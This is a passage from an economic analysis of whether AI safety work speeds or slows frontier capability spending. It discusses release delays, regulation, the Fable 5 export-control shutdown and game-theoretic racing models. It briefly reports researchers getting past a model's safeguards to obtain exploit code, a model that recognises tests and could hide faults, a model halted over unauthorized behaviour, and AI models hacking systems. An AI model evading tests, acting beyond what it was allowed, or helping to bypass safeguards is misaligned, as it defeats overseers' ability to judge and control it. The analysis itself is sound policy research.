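The six-week delay moves some spending from 2026 to 2027. Anthropic spends roughly $19 billion a year on research compute, or $2.2 billion every six weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of this would have gone to the delayed training run, and that Anthropic used those chips to serve customers instead. About $550 million of capability spending then moves to 2027. If 10 per cent more safety output had shortened the wait by 10 per cent, $55 million of that would have stayed in 2026. If K is $100–250 billion, ε is about 0.002 to 0.006 for 2026. Over two years the effect is zero, because Anthropic still pays for the run.

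Even the one-year effect disappears if the chips go to other capability experiments. Business Today reports that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and development.

This is also why delaying one training run delays AI as a whole so little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. It expects the 14-day waiting period to matter more if Anthropic keeps it in place while AI takes over AI research. That would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

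Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two views are compatible, because Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead over OpenAI in six weeks even if the delay hardly changed when somebody builds a dangerous model.

Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. This second group is about 2 per cent of the roughly 5,300 employees the company had at the end of September. Anthropic's personnel costs average about $1.2 million per employee per year. At that average, moving 100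 people shifts about $120 million a year from capability spending to safety.

That is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research compute, but capability research could lose more than that sum of money, because experienced team leaders are hard to replace. Losing the chips that go with them might matter more. Each percentage point of research compute moved from capability to safety is worth about $190 million a year.

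Anthropic moved more people to safety because the safety work needed for release was behind. If outside researchers had already supplied good enough misuse filters, some of those people might have stayed in capability research. Outside safety work can therefore crowd out more of a company's own safety work when the company has a binding release condition than when it has none.

Anthropic must make its minimum payments for computing even during a delay. Over the life of the contracts, these total $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, according to a report that thezvi quotes. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, or about $4.3 billion over six weeks. A release condition could reduce total spending over several years if Anthropic came to expect long waits and signed smaller contracts, but there is no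 sign of that yet.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious cost either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares when MSCI added them to its global indexes at the close of trading that day.

Reports that customers have moved from Anthropic to Google since then deserve even more caution. They rest on little data, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, so a programmer could have switched without hearing of the delay. The training delay also can't have deprived anyone of a product yet, because a model that started pretraining in November would hardly have been on sale by early December. The hold on general release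 could lose customers sooner. If customers do switch, the sales only move from one frontier developer to another, so the effect on K depends on what the two companies do next.

### Wei Dai's argument

If safeguards bring releases forward, some safety work might do harm. Wei Dai makes this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Company leaders and policymakers can understand "legible" problems, and are unlikely to allow an AI system into use while these look unsolved. Other problems are obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may go ahead without noticing them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that, for someone worried about human extinction, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, much like work on capability.

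Suppose a developer will have a very powerful model ready in 6 months, and researchers need 12 months to solve a visible problem and 24 months to solve a hidden one. The developer waits for the visible problem to be solved and deploys after 12 months, with 12 months of work left on the hidden problem. If more researchers join and solve the visible problem in 6 months, the developer deploys then, with 18 months of work left on the hidden problem. If instead someone convinces the developer that the hidden problem is real, it waits 24 months and deploys with both solved. This is why Dai thought that making a hidden problem visible was almost as good as solving it.

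In the smaller-of-two model, work on visible problems raises C, and convincing leaders of a hidden problem lowers C. The harm Dai describes can happen only while clearance is behind. If researchers were going to solve the visible problem in 5 months anyway, solving it sooner would not change the deployment date.

The strongest reply came from commenters who doubted that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved. One called the belief that they do wait the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If these commenters are right, solving visible problems makes AI safer without making it arrive sooner. A third commenter gave the example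 of the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic would hardly delay a model because that document was mediocre, so improving it would not bring the model's release forward.

Dai answered that the argument still holds for "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", whether or not these are the most visible ones. This keeps the logic intact but makes the claim much narrower, and applying it requires evidence about which problems companies wait to solve before they deploy.

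The cases of 2025 and 2026 partly answer this question. Anthropic waited because of the risks of biological weapons and hacking, and it is now waiting for better misuse filters and better protection of its weights. Improving those filters will probably bring its next general release forward, as Dai would predict. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorized behavior, but it released the earlier Astra even though its testers had said they could not judge whether it was safe. That problem was visible, and it may matter more than most, because a model that recognises tests could hide almost any other fault. The decision to release anyway is strong evidence for the commenters' side.

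Companies seem more willing to wait when they can picture a particular harm, such as a stolen model or a hacked hospital, than when a test has become uninformative. In this sample, which is small and biased towards companies that talk about safety, Dai's worry applies much more to misuse safeguards and security than to research on how to tell whether a model is honest. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that even Anthropic only sometimes accepts short-term costs for safety.

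The AI Futures Project's estimate also suggests that little time is at stake for now. If better security had let Anthropic start training in November as planned, people working on hidden problems would have lost about 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrived. A hold on sales may make even less difference to their time, because the company keeps building and using its models internally. As one commenter told Dai, some of the worst accidents could happen there, during testing or even training. The loss would be much larger if companies started to hold back their internal research for months until they had solved a particular problem, because whoever solved it would bring dangerous capabilities forward by months.

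## Does safety work lead to lighter or stricter regulation?

Safety research contributed to both the start and the end of the US government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards, and the Commerce Department restricted both models after learning of their report. Anthropic then built a better safeguard, and the department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. Because a company can't loosen a government's release conditions as it can its own, the effect of safety research on regulation could matter a good deal for capability spending.

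### Four ways that safety work changes the rules

Better safeguards and better tests can make a rule cheaper to obey. For example, the filter that Anthropic built in June blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Those false alarms annoy paying customers, so a more precise filter would let Anthropic satisfy the government at a lower cost. Cheaper compliance should raise capability spending, or at least limit how much a rule reduces it.

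Good test results and a record of cooperating with testers can persuade officials that they need fewer rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, uses this argument against new legislation. It points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release since 2024, and argues that if companies keep doing this voluntarily, the government can spot threats without a new law. It isn't clear whether this argument has changed any legislator's mind.

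Evidence of danger, which comes from tests for dangerous abilities and from researchers who deliberately break safeguards, pushes toward stricter regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes how such evidence changed Anthropic's position. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good binding rules, so it supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. After Claude Mythos demonstrated a frontier model's hacking abilities, Amodei called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for a government power to block dangerous models.

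Safety work can also make a standard easier to require by showing that it is achievable. Lawmakers can hardly demand a test that nobody knows how to run. Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy when it helped to pass California's disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025. That sequence fits the idea that legal duties follow voluntary practice, though it doesn't prove that the lawmakers needed an example.

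The same safety work can lead to lighter or stricter rules, depending on who uses it in an argument. The James Madison Institute treats voluntary testing before release as a reason to leave the law unchanged, while Amodei wants to make something very similar compulsory.

### From safety results to rules, and from rules to spending

In the regulation channel, safety output affects rules, and rules affect capability spending. Since a law either passes or doesn't, its probability is easier to work with than an elasticity of strictness. Let q be the change in the probability of a law, in percentage points, when safety output rises by 1 per cent, and let L be the fraction by which the law would change capability spending. The channel then contributes q × L to ε.

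Suppose a law would cut capability spending, K, by 10 per cent, so L is −0.1, and that 1 per cent more safety output makes the law 0.1 percentage points more likely. The contribution is then −0.01. If K/F is 100 and φ is 0.5, each extra dollar of safety funding lowers capability spending by 50 cents. If the same research had reassured lawmakers and made the law 0.1 percentage points less likely, each extra dollar would have raised capability spending by 50 cents.

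Estimates of q are mostly judgment, because major AI laws are rare and each one has many causes, including elections, lobbying and news stories. Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without a particular test result. A finding may also change the timing of regulation more than the outcome, as with RLHF. If Anthropic had not tested Mythos for hacking ability, somebody would probably have discovered that ability after release, and Washington might have reacted a few months later and more harshly.

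L is easier to study because a rule applies in a particular jurisdiction from a particular date. Researchers can compare the companies it covers with similar companies elsewhere, before and after that date. The difficulty is finding a comparison whose results apply to a handful of frontier developers.

### What a data protection law did to venture investment

The most studied example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began enforcing in May 2018. It requires companies to get consent before collecting personal data, to erase data on request and to report breaches, with fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) examines whether the regulation made investors less willing to fund young technology companies.

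Jia and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in an unregulated group from the change in the regulated one. If weekly deals fell from 100 to 90 in Europe while rising from 100 to 108 in the United States, the estimated effect would be −18 deals. The method assumes that, without the law, deals would have changed by the same amount in both groups. They applied it to 21,726 deals between July 2017 and September 2018, grouped by week, by country or US state, and by whether the company worked in health and finance or in other technology.

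After enforcement began, the EU had 17.6 per cent fewer weekly deals relative to the United States, and the average deal was 39.6 per cent smaller. The direct estimate for total investment was a drop of $3.38 million a week in each country and category, or about 15 per cent of the $23.18 million mean given in MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. That is much less than the halving implied by combining the first two estimates, probably because a few huge deals dominate the total. The median European deal was $1.42 million, while the mean was about $22 million.

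Only four months of the data came after enforcement began, so a pause could easily have looked like a lasting decline. The American comparison group wasn't entirely free of regulation either, since California adopted its own data law in June 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a later version of the study, extends the data to cover more than two years before the law's adoption and almost a year after enforcement, and also compares Europe with the rest of the world. INFORMS, which published it, reports 26.1 per cent fewer monthly deals. The effects were much smaller between adoption and enforcement, so investors evidently reacted more to enforcement than to the passing of the law. If investors in AI behave the same way, a new AI law might have little effect on spending for its first year or two.

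*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) narrows the finding. It adds a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't, to control for shocks that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent in the data-dependent industries. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* adds that European investors did not significantly reduce their investment in EU companies, and that the fall in American investment shrank over time. It estimates the loss at about $1.6 billion a year, roughly 1 per cent of K.

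The biggest problem with using these studies to estimate K is that investment can move between regions. Suppose Europe and the United States each start with $100 billion, and investors shift $10 billion from Europe to the United States. Europe falls to $90 billion and the United States rises to $110 billion, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of $20 billion, although worldwide investment hasn't changed. K is a worldwide total, so these studies could show a large effect when the effect on K is zero.

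Frontier developers are also very different from the typical company in this research. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 per cent of the value of global AI investment. If a rule halved the value of all the other deals, the total would fall by only 13.5 per cent. Jia and colleagues found the harm concentrated in companies less than three years old, which have few customers and small legal departments. A compliance bill of $10 million could put one of those companies out of business, but it would be about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's quarterly compute spending.

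### Rules that attract money, and rules for AI

Regulation doesn't always reduce investment. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) studied the EU's rules for cryptocurrency companies, comparing European start-ups with similar ones in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. They found that the rules raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 per cent. Funding for late-stage companies rose by 14 to 17 per cent, while funding for early-stage companies did not change significantly. A plausible explanation is that investors would rather put large sums into a licensed company than into one that a regulator might shut down.

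Frontier AI is more like those late-stage companies, since investors are committing enormous sums under rules that nobody can predict. A clear law could therefore raise K even if compliance were expensive. Safety research that leads to a stricter law might not reduce spending, so the sign of L isn't obvious.

There is little evidence on the effects of AI rules themselves. After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the number of new AI start-ups fell in the EU relative to the United States, but approvals of AI medical devices showed no clear change. Both results are weak evidence about companies that train frontier models. ChatGPT was also released between the proposal and the law, and the boom that followed was centred on American companies, which could explain some of the relative fall in EU start-ups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns of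 the same problem with India's new data law, which takes effect just as Indian companies adopt AI. It recommends comparing them with companies that adopted AI without being subject to the regulation.

Such a comparison is hard to find. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* used November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as the dividing date in four yearly comparisons. In three of them, the groups were already diverging before that date, which breaks the assumption the method depends on. Finding a comparison for frontier developers is even harder, because nearly all are in the United States or China and there are too few to split into groups.

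### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A model can help where data can't. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for medical screening. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
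2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level s₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level s₁, or leaves it alone.

Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that customers pay for. If the developer's share of revenue is δ, the two profits are

Developer: δ·s₁ − s₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)·s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

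The squares mean that each further step in safety costs more than the last. Without rules, the developer stops at δ/2 and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/2, so the final level is 0.5 however they split the money. With an equal split, the formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
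| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 lets the developer stop investing in safety altogether, even though the product was already safer than that. The specialist must now reach 0.49 or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a tiny profit by doing all the work. The product ends up slightly less safe, and the developer is richer. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version, as long as both companies get part of the revenue, there is always some weak rule on the specialist alone that backfires.

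A strict rule on the specialist alone makes the product safe, but the developer takes all the profit. With rules for both, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than it did without regulation. The companies could not have achieved this by promising each other to invest, because each would gain by cutting back once the other had paid. The law makes the promise binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. Less flatteringly, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own lead.

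Laufer and colleagues then add performance as a second thing customers pay for, and solve 49,686 versions of the game by computer. They also vary how safety work affects the cost of performance work. When safety and performance work make each other more expensive, stricter rules on both companies weaken their incentive to improve performance. Both companies invest in both and exceed the legal minimum when the two kinds of work make each other cheaper. Safety research that reduces the conflict between them would therefore make the same law discourage capability work less.

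The model has no rival developers and no catastrophes, and its regulator catches every violation. Performance also isn't the same as capability spending. Still, the model suggests that a law's effect on K may depend on whom the law covers. In the second row of the table, the developer saves money on safety and could spend some of the savings on capability, so a weak law that covers only the businesses that use AI might raise K slightly.

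### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which companies would let the government examine their most advanced AI models before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement of what Mythos could do. This is the clearest case in 2026 of safety testing leading to a government rule, and it came from an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone.

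The details are harder to connect with safety research. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. One difference, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), is how long the government can have a model before the developer may release it to other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. Mythos was no less dangerous in June than in May, so lobbying is a more likely reason for the change than any new safety finding.

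The review can last up to 30 days. Better safeguards can bring a release forward if officials end the review early when tests go well, but safety research has no effect on the wait if they always take the full 30 days.

The order also stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, and Just Security noted that the order cited no law that would have allowed one. Ten days later, the government kept a model off the market by other means.

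### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defence partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

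The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that older and weaker models could do the same things, and that its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. On this evidence, the discovery of a fairly minor weakness led to a very strong response. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it did not follow from any formal test or agreed threshold.

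The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new filter, and CAISI had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic, quoted in Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, that the company had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government to address the risks". He also listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity.

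Safety work therefore probably helped to end the shutdown, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much. The government may have cared more about the promises than about the filter. Its handling of Mythos 5 suggests this. On 26 June, four days before Fable 5 was cleared, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, although it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. For Mythos 5, officials seem to have relied on knowing who the users were.

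The shutdown had no visible effect on Anthropic's capability spending, since its compute bill rose to nearly $10 billion in the following quarter. The settlement may have a small lasting effect, because Anthropic promised the government dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, without giving an amount. Unless the company buys extra chips for this, the compute will come from other work, some of it on capability.

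### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Under the new system, OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 and its launch plans in advance, and on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited release.

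Neither side has published test results that explain why the model's release was delayed or why it was then allowed. The Center for American Progress suspects that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. If so, the Amazon report also affected OpenAI's release, even though it contained nothing about OpenAI's model. The twelve-day delay was too short to have changed how much OpenAI spends on capability.

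The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. This secrecy makes it harder for safety work to make compliance cheaper, because researchers can't design a cheap way to meet a standard they haven't seen. It also makes investment riskier, whereas the cryptocurrency rules seem to have made it less risky.

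CAISI depends on companies to share their models and findings, but the Atlantic Council warns that they may stop if what they share can get a product banned. A government that reacts harshly to each finding of danger may therefore receive fewer findings, which could reduce their total effect on rules.

### Europe and Congress

The EU has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Four months is too short to tell whether good safety results lead to gentler treatment or whether the powers have changed anyone's spending. Experience with GDPR suggests watching what happens once companies expect real penalties.

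The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are among the bills in Congress that would give government oversight of frontier models a legal basis. The Center for American Progress supports the effort partly because of recent incidents in which AI models hacked other systems. Such incidents strengthen the case for a law, but the bills also respond to the executive branch's secrecy and to fear that a president could use decisions about model releases to reward friends. Better safeguards would not address either concern.

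Amodei's proposal would require tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that a developer can keep its training just under such a limit, then make the model more capable with methods that need little compute. A law worded this way might lower spending on the largest training runs while raising it on everything else. Safety research that made the tests quick and cheap would remove much of the reason to avoid them.

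## How do rivals change the response?

A safeguard or a law that changes one developer's capability spending also changes what its rivals want to spend. Suppose there are only two firms, and a safety result leads the first to spend an extra $100 million before the second reacts. If each firm matches half of any change the other makes, the first ends up spending about $133 million more and the second about $67 million more. The total increase is $200 million, so the race multiplier, 1/(1−ρ), is 2, where ρ is the fraction each firm matches.

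If each firm instead moves in the opposite direction by half of the other's change, the first firm still spends $133 million more, but the second spends $67 million less, so the total rises by only $67 million. The first firm's accounts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether rivalry enlarges or shrinks the response.

### Does a race make ρ positive?

ρ can be small even when competition is fierce. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe, and then dispute, the usual picture of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to change course when the other does, and ρ is zero in this game.

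Company leaders describe a different situation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant it, restraint at one firm makes restraint more attractive at the other, and ρ is positive.

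The reaction may also depend on who is ahead. Many models make a firm's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance, p₁/(p₁ + p₂). The first firm's gain from a little more performance is then

p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)²

When both firms are at 1, this gain is 0.25. If the rival improves to 1.1, it is still 0.249, so evenly matched firms barely react to each other. On this account, a leader at 1 has a reason to spend more as its rival climbs from 0.5 to 1, because the gain rises from 0.22 to 0.25. If the rival then moves from 1 to 2 while the firm stays at 1, the gain falls back to 0.22, and the firm has a reason to spend a little less.

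### A race past a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their model is especially useful here because it includes safety progress directly.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms can't affect g. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It then occurs at a yearly rate λ, called the hazard, which may grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

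Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

In the model, each developer's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the danger is the only reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always move at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that are both at the threshold advance at speed g, so they stay on it and never face danger. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. A leader past the threshold may pause while safety and its rival catch up, but if it is too far past, it keeps racing.

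The speed g is the closest thing in the model to safety output. How capability responds to it depends on which equilibrium the firms are in:

- When they race, their speed is 1 whatever g is. Faster safety progress makes the race less dangerous without changing its pace, so the elasticity of capability speed is zero.
- When they pace along the threshold, their speed is g. Safety progress that is 1 per cent faster lets them go 1 per cent faster, so the elasticity is 1.
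- Near the boundary between the two, slightly faster safety progress can tip the firms from racing into pacing, and capability slows down.

The last case occurs because a firm that paces gives up the difference between full speed and g, so it gives up less when safety moves faster.

### Working through a constant hazard

The boundary is easy to find when the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Take two firms that start level on the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year, and let r be the rate at which they discount future profits. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they never face a disaster. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but each year's profits depend on having survived until then. The two values are

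Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the firms avoid, and the right side is the growth they give up.

Suppose α − β is 0.2, so profits grow by about 20 per cent a year when both firms race. Suppose also that λ is 0.06, so the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent a year, and that r is 0.3. The results are as follows.

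| Speed of safety progress, g | Growth given up by pacing | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 7.1 | 6.25 |

Racing has the higher payoff in the first row and pacing in the second, with the change at g = 0.7. If safety progress rose by 3 per cent, from 0.69 to 0.71, and the firms switched as soon as pacing had the higher payoff, capability development would slow by 29 per cent, from 1 to 0.71.

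But firms don't always reach the outcome that is better for both. In equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the equilibria depend on where the hazard lies relative to two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level can't sustain permanent pacing with strategies that depend only on the current state. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

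The upper cutoff contains α alone because a firm that slows down by itself loses the whole benefit of its own progress, and its rival's progress still hurts it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start.

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.3, the cutoffs at g = 0.8 are 0.04 and 0.10. A hazard of 0.06 lies between them, so the firms will pace if each expects the other to pace, and race if each expects the other to race. Faster safety progress has made pacing possible but does not guarantee it. The racing equilibrium disappears only when g passes 0.88, and this result assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive however close g comes to 1.

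The response also depends on where the firms start. With g still at 0.8, if both firms are already past the threshold by more than about half a year of full-speed progress, they would rather keep racing than pause for the seven or eight months that safety needs to catch up. A sudden safety breakthrough could shrink that gap enough to make them stop and wait. But if the firms were already keeping pace with the threshold, the same breakthrough would move it ahead of them, and they would race to reach it.

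Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, has no moving threshold, and waiting doesn't make anything safer. A firm that stops developing stops for good and keeps the profits from what it has built. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, they stop roughly where the hazard overtakes the proportional gain in profit from further progress. If that gain is a constant α and the hazard is h times the level of capability, they stop at a capability level of α/h. Safety research that lowers h by 10 per cent therefore raises that level by 11 per cent. Safety work can slow a race when waiting makes development safer, but when waiting doesn't, safety work mostly leads firms to develop more capability before they stop.

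### Hidden models and mistrust

A pacing firm has to know what its rival is doing. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which a firm's latest progress stays hidden. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has stopped pacing, and then races forever. A longer lag weakens that threat, because a firm that secretly races can build up a lead before its rival notices.

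With the numbers above and g at 0.8, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 2.7 years under their formula, much longer than any real developer keeps a model to itself. At g = 0.72, closer to the boundary, the limit is under four months. Anthropic had Claude Mythos for about that long before it sold a model of the same class to the public. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track and reveal their internal progress.

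Monitoring a rival doesn't help if the rival would never stop. *Racing to Ruin* allows for this by letting each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that races whatever happens. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. When trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can even do harm at middling levels of trust, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

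These results cast doubt on using a single value of ρ. Two firms in a settled race ignore small changes in each other's behavior, but two firms that pace may respond to one visible departure by racing forever. A multiplier estimated before such a departure would not capture the switch to racing.

### Three labs and one prize

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies a race between three labs in which a catastrophe at one destroys what all of them have built. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats the best human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its compute to safety, chooses what share goes to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

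The labs compete for a commercial prize. If lab n finishes after Tₙ months, its chance of winning is

exp(−κTₙ) / Σ exp(−κTₘ)

where the sum runs over all the labs and κ sets how much an early finish helps. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With two rivals level behind it, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time.

A month of delay gives safety research time to work. Let V be the amount by which one more month lowers the hazard added up over the whole period. If the three labs decided together, they would accept the month whenever V was above their discount rate r, which is 0.25 per cent a month. A lab deciding for itself is harder to persuade, for two reasons. With N labs, it counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds. It also loses ground in the contest. It therefore waits only if

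V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to lose. With three labs and π at 0.5, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so a racing lab demands 33 times as much safety for each month of delay as the labs would together. The race takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule the labs would take 69 months, with a chance of about 6 per cent.

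These figures describe a scenario, and the contest's importance in it is largely an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the requirement for a month's delay falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent. The hazard that each lab ignores then explains more of the excess risk than the contest does, averaged over the two orders in which they can be removed.

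The effect of safety research on the race is more surprising. Gan varies how much safety knowledge the labs gain each month and lets them choose their research shares again:

| Safety knowledge gained per month, relative to baseline | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe if that share stayed at 50% | Chance after labs adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 86% | 89% |
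| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 32% | 44% |

From the baseline upwards, more effective safety research makes labs race faster, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain in safety. Raising its effectiveness from 1 to 1.25 times the baseline increases the research share, with an elasticity of about 0.9. From 0.75 to 1, the elasticity is about −2.2, because labs slow down. Labs have most reason to wait when safety research is moderately effective. If it achieves little, waiting isn't worth falling behind rivals, and if it achieves a great deal, little danger is left for another month to remove.

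Nobody knows which side of that turning point real developers are on. An elasticity of 0.9 is also far too high to apply to K today. Risk compensation requires that labs hold back to start with, and the 0.9 comes from a scenario with enormous danger, where they hold back a great deal. In that scenario, all the extra research compute is diverted from serving customers, which earns Gan's labs nothing.

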